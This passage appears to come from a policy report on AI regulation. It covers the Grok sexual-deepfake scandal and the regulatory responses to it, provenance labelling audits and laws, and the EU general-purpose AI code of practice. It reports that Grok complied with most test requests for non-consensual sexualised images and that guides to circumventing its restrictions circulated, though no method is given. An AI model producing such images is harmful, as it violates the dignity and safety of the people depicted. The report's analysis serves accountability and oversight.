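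xAI was in the position of the firm that cuts corners alone in the earlier testing game, which gets a payoff of 14. But its main rivals didn't follow, so the looser practice never became the standard. Regulators only had to make one company meet a norm that others were keeping. That is easier than tightening a norm the whole industry has loosened, because xAI could hardly argue that refusing requests for sexualised images of real people was impractical when its rivals were already doing it.

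### Two restrictions in a week

X tightened its rules twice in January 2026, each time shortly after a regulator had acted.

- 2 January: The French government accused Grok of generating "clearly illegal" sexual content and flagged a possible breach of EU law, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026).
- 5 January: Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain its actions, according to RTTNews' *UK’s Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*.
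- 8 or 9 January: X limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying users. Conger and colleagues give the earlier date and The Independent the later one.
- 12 January: Ofcom opened a formal investigation, after X had replied to its questions.
- 14 January: California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an inquiry, which Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported. On the same day X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported.
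- 16 January: Bonta ordered xAI to stop creating sexual deepfakes and helping others to create them. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing.
- 26 January: The European Commission announced an investigation into X. It had reacted to the new limits by promising to "carefully assess" them.

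Malaysia and the Philippines went further than any of these regulators and blocked Grok. They lifted the blocks after X announced its new limits. A block makes a company lose users immediately, whereas an investigation may take a year to produce a fine.

The first restriction left the tool available to anyone who paid. xAI justified this as a way to stop anonymous abuse, which is reasonable up to a point because subscribers are easier to trace. The restriction also significantly reduced the number of images. But xAI would not have kept selling access to the images if it had considered them unacceptable.

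The wording of the second restriction is the best evidence of why X acted. The block on editing photographs through the Grok account applied to everyone, but X stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement DW quoted. Public outrage peaked in the same fortnight, so the dates alone don't distinguish its effect from that of the regulators. However, outrage would not explain why X made one of its limits depend on local law.

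### Testing the new limits

The Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person.

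Reuters tested Grok again on 27 and 28 January, and it complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything. If Grok's underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large between the two tests would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the second test is weak evidence of improvement.

These results are compatible with a real change on X itself. Grok's public account had stopped producing images on the earlier scale, and Conger and colleagues found that it mostly ignored requests for bikinis, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't extend to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

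X was also slow to remove the images. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on 15 January. After X removed a post, people could still open the image through its direct URL.

Later checks found more failures. The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* reports that the campaign group Offlimits used Grok to make a video of an undressed person shortly before a Dutch court hearing in March. In June, the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the restrictions circulated openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). InternetUA's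 *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that users described what they wanted in veiled terms, and that some of the material disappeared only after WIRED asked about it. WIRED's search shows that xAI had not solved the problem, but it doesn't give a refusal rate, so it can't show whether Grok was stricter in June than in January.

### Slow penalties

The Dutch court was the first to set a financial penalty for further violations. On 26 March it prohibited xAI and X from generating or distributing images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform as long as people could use it to make illegal content. The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A company that ignored the order would reach that maximum after 100 days.

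Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a service. But nine months after opening its case against X, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) records that in October the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content, because X had fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see pornography.

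The Commission's inquiry was still pending on 3 December, when Vergnolle described it as a test of whether the EU can enforce its Digital Services Act. That law already required X to assess the risks its service creates. X had published three annual reports without assessing Grok, and one of them rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it.

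Lawsuits may cost more. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them about Grok. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November, alleging that it had deliberately given Grok weak safeguards to attract users. xAI has meanwhile tried to put responsibility on its users. According to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026), it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

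### Whom the laws bind

A law against intimate deepfakes can apply to the person who asks for an image, the platform that spreads it or the company whose model makes it. American, British and European rules divide duties among these three differently.

| | User | Platform | Model's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Crime to publish an intimate image without consent | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | No duty to prevent generation |
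| UK law | Crime to create or request one | Must assess risks, limit the spread and remove illegal images | Offence for image generators made or adapted to produce child abuse images |
| EU ban | Only someone using AI professionally, and for this purpose | Only if it supplies or uses the AI system itself | Must not supply a system made for this purpose or lacking adequate safeguards |

The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025 and covers AI-made images as well as real ones. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process, and since May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission has been able to penalise those that don't comply. A platform has to act only once a victim complains, so a company can let its chatbot make the image and still satisfy this part of the Act by deleting it in time. State law may go further. In his letter, Bonta also accused xAI of facilitating such images, partly under a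 California deepfake law that was only two weeks old, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026).

In early 2026 Britain brought into force an offence of creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. In January ministers also promised to criminalise supplying tools designed to make such images. That ban might not cover a general chatbot like Grok unless prosecutors could prove that xAI had set it up for that purpose.

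Britain's Online Safety Act imposes duties on platforms and treats an AI-made image that someone shares like any other post. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. But Katten's *Ofcom’s investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Act doesn't cover chatbots that talk only to their own user, don't search several websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in the investigation of X.

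The EU has imposed the clearest duty on developers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added intimate deepfakes and CSAM to the practices that the AI Act prohibits, with effect from 2 December 2026. A provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market or into service, breaks the ban in either of two cases:

1. The system's purpose is to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to produce CSAM.
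2. The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and correct misuse.

A general chatbot can fall under the second case. According to the regulation's preamble, developers can use measures such as refusal training, filters and cleaned training data, which are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. This is the reverse of an adjustment clause, because when careful developers improve their filters, the legal minimum also rises for developers who lag behind.

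However, the ban, which the scandal helped prompt, would not cover many of the images that researchers counted in January. For adults, it covers only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it does not apply to an unwanted picture of a woman in a bikini. X's own rule on editing photographs is stricter in this respect, but X could relax it without breaking the ban. The AI Act also excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph would face other criminal laws instead.

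Violating the new AI Act ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed this ban or should have enforced the rules it had. Regulators could have used the Digital Services Act to make X assess Grok, but the ban also applies to a chatbot with its own app and no social network attached. The ban therefore fills a gap, though it will need faster enforcement than the existing rules have had.

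### Small apps and downloadable models

One objection to limits on Grok is that people can make these images with other tools. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that apps for undressing women in photographs have existed since about 2019. People can also run downloadable image models on their own computers without a company's filters.

The EU ban covers undressing apps, but the maximum fine for small firms is the lower of the two amounts. An app with a turnover of €2 million a year would face at most €140,000, and its owner may be anonymous or outside Europe. Under the preamble, corrective measures for downloadable models should be reasonable given how the developer released the system. If someone else has to modify a model significantly to make it produce intimate images, the original developer isn't responsible under the second case. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026),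 AlgorithmWatch had asked lawmakers to spare open-source development and to hold companies liable only for systems without adequate safeguards. The final text is close to that position.

Mainstream access arguably accounts for the scale of the problem. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said that earlier undressing tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted about 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because videos take more work than still images. But Grok's own output also rose fourteenfold once the tool was easy to use and Musk had drawn attention to it. The drop after X began charging suggests that even a small obstacle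 puts many people off.

This is a good argument for regulating the largest services first, especially because Grok posted its images where the victims' friends and colleagues could see them. It is less convincing for images that people make in private. Nobody can count those the way Conger and colleagues counted public posts, so some of the fall on X may be due to users moving to Grok's own app, smaller services or models on their own computers.

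## Labels for AI-generated content

A provenance label is a visible notice or machine-readable mark that identifies content as made or altered with AI. It is a more modest safeguard than having the model refuse to produce the content. The signatories of the 2023 White House pledge promised to develop such marks, and academics gave them an average score of 92% on that commitment. Yet when journalists posted AI images and videos on five large platforms in 2025, the platforms labelled only a third of them. Both figures can be right because a company can develop a good mark without viewers ever seeing a notice.

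### From the generator to the viewer

An automatic label depends on three steps:

1. The generator attaches a mark to the file.
2. The mark survives editing and uploading.
3. The platform reads the mark and shows a notice.

Content Credentials, a common label, are signed records that name the tool that made a file. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains the standard. The digital signature lets software check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it. But a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and some websites remove the record from uploaded files.

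Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark that the generator adds by making tiny changes to the image itself. It can therefore survive a screenshot, but heavy editing may destroy it, and a platform needs a matching detector to read it. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names OpenAI, Apple and Nvidia among the developers working with Google on trust across platforms. If that work leads to shared detectors, platforms will be able to read watermarks more easily.

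If each of the three steps succeeds 80% of the time, viewers see a label on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of AI content. Perfecting one step raises the total only to 64%. Labeling 90% of the content would require each step to succeed about 97% of the time.

Using both marks helps. If each has a 64% chance of reaching the platform and they fail independently, at least one arrives 87% of the time. A platform that shows a notice on 80% of the files that arrive with a mark then labels 70% of the content. Better marks could raise that share to at most 80%, because the platform still fails to label one marked file in five.

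The companies also have to use compatible formats. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for news media, explained several mismatches that a test exposed in March 2026. It said OpenAI and Google identified AI images through Content Credentials, while Meta used an older metadata field. Instagram apparently read the older field but not Content Credentials, and LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex version of Content Credentials. An image from Meta's generator could therefore reach LinkedIn with its mark intact but appear without a label.

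### Two audits of five platforms

Meta, LinkedIn and Google promised in 2024 to help users recognise AI content. In May 2024, TikTok became the first social network to label it automatically, but only when a file had Content Credentials, according to MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024).

In October 2025, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, checked whether the platforms had kept these promises. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which poor coordination with other companies is unlikely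 to explain.

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said that labelling would improve. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally. In those cases the credentials reach the platform intact, but it chooses not to show them to users.

In March 2026 Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. The result depended partly on which device Indicator uploaded from.

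Indicator reported that every platform except Instagram had improved since October, but the two samples are too different to measure the improvement. The October audit covered 516 posts, while the March audit covered 200 files, and one file can become five posts. The October audit also included content from TikTok's own tool, which was not among the three generators used in March.

The choice of generators matters even more. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, so it scored about two thirds on a test with roughly equal numbers of files from each. Pinterest got the same score by recognising OpenAI's and Meta's content but not Google's. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube would all have scored 100% if Indicator had used only OpenAI's tools, and LinkedIn would have scored zero if it had used only Meta's. Pinterest's rise from 55% to 67% could therefore come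 from a different mix of files.

Two specific changes are better evidence of progress. Google was adding Content Credentials more consistently, and TikTok was now labelling some content from other companies' generators, whereas in October it had labelled no AI videos from outside tools. Still, two audits five months apart are too few to establish a trend, and the platform with the worst score in March hadn't improved.

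David Evan Harris, the Berkeley researcher who had asked Runway about its old Stable Diffusion model, told Indicator that the results showed voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Harris helped write California's labelling law, so he is not a neutral observer. His judgement is also a little too harsh, since several platforms improved before the Californian and European duties began. But the companies already knew those duties were coming, so the improvement isn't clearly a success for voluntary action.

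### Duties in China, California and the EU

China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require generators to add visible labels and metadata marks, and platforms to check uploads for those marks. On 28 April 2026 the Chinese internet regulator warned three AI services owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, about missing labels and ordered them to fix the problem, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026). This is an early sign of enforcement against a large company, though a warning is a mild penalty.

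California passed SB 942, its AI Transparency Act, in 2024. It applied to generators with more than a million monthly users and was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it until 2 August, to match the European timetable, as the National Law Review explains. The Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) lists three duties for the companies behind the generators:

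- put a hidden mark in the content
- give users the option of a visible one
- provide a free public tool that detects the company's own output

The 2025 bill that introduced the delay also broadened the duties. From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check for standard provenance data, show users what they find and not knowingly remove it. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must be able to mark genuine recordings. On 30 September 2026, California enacted SB 1000, which immediately removed the million-user threshold that had exempted smaller companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

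The EU's equivalent is Article 50 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it divides duties between providers and deployers. The provider of a generator must mark its output, including text, in machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. A deployer, which uses the generator professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes. It must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

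| | China | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Companies that offer generators | Companies that offer generators | Companies that offer generators |
| Who must disclose | Generators and platforms | Large platforms, from 2027 | Professional users, for deepfakes and some text |
| Duty on platforms that only host content | Check for marks and add notices | Find, show and preserve marks, from 2027 | None under Article 50 |
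| Penalty | Depends on other Chinese laws | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force | September 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for marks from existing generators |

When someone posts a deepfake on social media in a personal capacity, Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to show viewers a notice. The person posting is exempt, and a social network that only hosts other people's posts is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages such networks to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to. The generator's provider must still ensure that the image is marked. Other laws, including the Digital Services Act, may also apply to the platform.

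California's penalty looks small. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is negligible for a company the size of Google. Courts might count many violations on the same day, but only government lawyers can sue under the Act. The EU's maximum fine is much more serious for a large company. For a small company, the cap is the lower of the two amounts, as it is under the ban on intimate deepfakes.

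The EU also gave companies with generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output. This extension was in the regulation that banned intimate deepfakes, which came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Content made before August needs no marks or labels, except for text on public matters that is published later.

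### A voluntary code with a law behind it

Companies can show that they comply with Article 50 by following the code of practice the Commission published in June 2026. The code generally requires providers to use several layers of marking (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The layers should protect against the failure of any one mark, but they can't ensure that a platform shows a notice.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to obey Article 50. Regulators expect it to compare its own measures with the code's, and it may face more requests for information. Neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul commitments had a legal requirement like this behind them. The chairs who led work on the provider section credit California's law with an "instrumental role" in the European negotiations, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency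 Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, according to the European Commission (2026). The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and many advertising agencies. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers. Adobe, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI are not on the list. Some of these absentees may mark their content well, and Adobe has helped lead the work on Content Credentials, but xAI's absence is consistent with its record.

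### What changed after August 2026

Platforms and advertisers were already adjusting before the August deadline. Constantin (2026) noted in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that YouTube had started labelling AI videos automatically. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that TikTok's systems had labelled more than three billion videos. Without knowing how many AI videos TikTok carries, nobody can calculate a success rate from that figure.

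Ten days after the new duties began, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS published a test of public detectors. They looked at 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Midjourney and the music generator Suno, whose generators had enough traffic to meet California's original threshold. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that only six had a dedicated public detector. In 243 tests, only one company's detector correctly identified all the images from its own generator.

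This was poor compliance with a duty that companies had known about since 2024. The seven companies without a detector weren't necessarily breaking European law yet, because existing generators had until December to comply, but California's duty already applied. More companies may have detectors now. Meta and TikTok were among those that introduced them in the summer of 2026, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU (2026)). Meta described its detector as a research demo in July, when Reinisch (2026) announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that the company would join the code.

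The detector test can't serve as a third audit alongside the two earlier ones, because a detector helps someone who already suspects a picture and checks it, whereas a label reaches people who are only scrolling past. Indicator's list of articles from late November includes no third audit of the platforms, so there is no direct comparison of their labels before and after the laws took effect.

In a later study of advertising, the detection company Resemble AI examined Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands and judged that one in 11 contained AI media. Only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed this (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). Resemble AI sells detection tools, so it benefits from finding undisclosed AI, and its software will have made some mistakes. But mistakes are unlikely to explain such a low disclosure rate. Even if the software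 had wrongly flagged 5% of the files without AI media, about half of the 3,379 would still contain it, and the disclosure rate would be about 0.1%.

European law requires visible disclosure only for deepfakes and certain text, so not all of those ads needed a label. However, Resemble AI considered 70% of the flagged files realistic, and New York also has a labelling law for ads. The finding is hard to reconcile with Meta's policy, in effect since June, of automatically disclosing AI in ads. According to Billo's description of the policy, Meta detects other companies' AI through C2PA data. This may explain the discrepancy, because Meta's scan would find nothing if an advertiser's editing software had removed the data.

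Music platforms have had similar trouble. YouTube began labeling AI-generated music in its music service and main app in October 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*). In December, *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) reported that well-known AI artists such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue had no labels on YouTube, Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer or Tidal. A few prominent artists are not enough to estimate a failure rate across millions of songs, but they should have been among the easiest to find.

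### A first floor

The first automatic labels for AI content on any social network date from May 2024, so the networks had no common labelling practice that competition could have weakened. The new laws are an attempt to set a first minimum standard rather than restore an earlier one.

Competition can still keep that floor low. Labels reduce engagement, especially for emotional content, according to Billo, which sells video ads and so has an interest in the matter. If that is right, an advertiser who labels an AI-made video loses viewers to a rival who doesn't, much like the careful firm in the earlier testing game. A platform that labels thoroughly may similarly lose advertisers. A legal duty on all of them removes much of this disadvantage, but only if regulators catch the firms that ignore it. Until they do, companies can in practice leave out anything they won't be penalized for omitting,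 which in August 2026 apparently included the detector.

A label that users can remove is open to fair criticism, but it can count as a minimum standard because a company that attaches one is still taking more care than one that attaches nothing. Both laws also call for durable marks, as far as is technically feasible. California requires the hidden mark to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", and the EU's guidelines call for marks that withstand ordinary editing and deliberate attacks. The guidelines allow less robust metadata only in narrow cases, such as a car's built-in navigation system. Content Credentials alone would probably not be enough for an ordinary image generator, because a screenshot removes them.

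Removable marks are most useful for the large amount of AI content whose makers aren't trying to hide anything. They are much less useful against fraud, because a fraudster can choose a generator that adds no mark.

Incomplete labelling may also lead people to trust whatever has no label. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-made. If the platform labels half of those, 150 of the 850 pictures without labels are still AI-made, or 18%. If it labels only 14%, the rate Indicator measured on Instagram, the figure is 27%, barely below the 30% there would be with no labels. On such a platform, a missing label is almost no evidence that a picture is real. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned in Indicator's March audit that incomplete labelling could have unexpected effects on trust online.

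These rules are hardest to apply to downloadable generators. Article 50 covers complete open-source systems but not a model that a developer publishes as a component for others to build on. Starting in January 2027, California's 2025 bill forbids hosting sites from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required marks. This could keep some such generators off the main download sites, but people could still download a compliant one and delete the code that adds the marks.

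## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. Much of the code resembles what companies had promised at the White House and in Seoul, but this time a regulator, the Commission's AI Office, can check whether they follow it.

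### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

Article 53 of the Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider must document the model for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

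Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. The threshold is currently 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training, according to CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. CSET lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above it. Biden's reporting duty had started at ten times that threshold. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks of developing, selling or using them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

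Companies may rely on the code to demonstrate that they meet these obligations. *Article 55* requires a company that doesn't to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A company that refuses to sign therefore has the same obligations but loses a ready-made way of proving that it meets them.

Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

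### What the safety chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and CSET judged that it went far beyond what the industry was doing in 2025.

Like the Seoul commitments, the code starts with a safety framework. For the main risks, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one its model hasn't reached. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and the company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The tier requirement is a real addition, because some of the frameworks written after Seoul had no capability thresholds.

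In the risk assessment that follows, companies must always examine four dangers: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also look for other dangers their model might pose. For each one, the company tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. It then adds a safety margin, because tests can underestimate what a model can do and users can get around safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company has to fix the problem before going ahead, and may have to withdraw a model that is already on sale.

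Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods. The testers of OpenAI's o3 had only days, and the White House pledge did not specify a length of time. The 20 days are an example, not a strict minimum, but a company that allowed three days would have to explain that to a regulator.

Independent evaluators must also test the model, with access to the version that has the fewest safeguards. A company can go without them if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Models that closely resemble a safe older one are also exempt.

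A company must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains the test results, random samples of the model's answers, any available reports from outside evaluators and a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable. If the AI Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late. Google took about that long to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but under the code it would have had to send the AI Office, without delay, an interim report justifying the release.

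The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. The public doesn't get to read the report, and signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. The reporting deadlines start from the day it learns that its model was involved.

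| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and stolen weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

### If a rival has released a similar model

The code has no equivalent of OpenAI's adjustment clause. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable", and makes no exception for what competitors have done.

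Other companies' models do affect some of the duties. A signatory doesn't have to protect a model's weights if the model is "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the exemption also comes closer to a ratchet than anything else in the chapter, because when one developer publishes a very capable model, the security duty ends for every weaker model, whoever owns it.

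A signatory can also skip outside evaluation, and some reporting, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. A careless rival's model would rarely qualify as the reference, because the reference must have passed the code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the code came out, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The signatory also needs detailed knowledge of how the reference model works, which it will seldom have about a competitor's closed model. The exemption reduces the checking a company must do without letting it accept more risk.

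A company could still argue that its model adds little danger because people can already get the same help from rivals' models. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code lists the abilities of other models on the market among the things a company might study. Meta's framework uses a similar test, whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. The code's requirement to define tiers by the model's own abilities makes this argument harder to make. The AI Office will also see the argument in full, and its response to the first company that tries it will matter more than the code's wording.

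The code can also raise standards, because signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". If one company develops a better test or safeguard, the others may have to catch up. The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes similarly requires companies to keep up with better safeguards.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026.

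| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters, and earlier the Seoul commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed all three chapters, but not the Seoul commitments | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
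| Refused | Meta |

DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. If they offer models in the EU, they have the same duties as other providers, because the law applies regardless of where a company is based.

xAI announced its partial signature in the summer of 2025. It supported AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it complained that other parts of the Act and the code would hurt innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It now has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

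Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit, because the code's 20 days of testing and five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack aren't in the Act. The first is odd, because without the code Meta has to guess what the AI Office will accept as adequate, which seems less certain than following a document the Commission has already endorsed.

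*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that by 30 July 2026 Meta still hadn't signed the code and xAI had signed no further chapters. Meta did sign the separate code on labels that month.

xAI's signature was a small step forward for a company that had stayed out of the White House pledge, but it is poor evidence of better conduct. The safety chapter names CSAM and intimate images made without consent among the examples that companies should draw on when they list possible risks. Five months after xAI said it would sign, Grok was undressing people on X. The AI Office couldn't yet fine anyone for a poor risk assessment, and xAI's assessment, if it made one, isn't public.

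Mistral is a more hopeful case, at least formally. According to METR, it had published no safety framework under the Seoul commitments. As a signatory of the code, it must give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk, although outsiders may never see it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider just for refusing to answer an information request, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

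For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover. Losing access to the EU market could cost more. For example, a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, all of it from one model, would lose about 3.3% of its annual revenue if the Commission kept that model off the market for two months.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out how inspections work. The Commission can require access to a model's source code and weights, and to the computers that run it. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the inspectors are testing, so the company can't easily tailor its answers. In an urgent case involving a risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the company has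 broken the Act. Developers can read the grounds for this in advance, which they couldn't do when the US government made Anthropic suspend access to a model.

The AI Office may struggle to use all this. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission wanted 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. A call to expand the EU's capacity for evaluating models is meant to have that capacity working only by 2027, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. Until then, the AI Office will depend heavily on information from companies.

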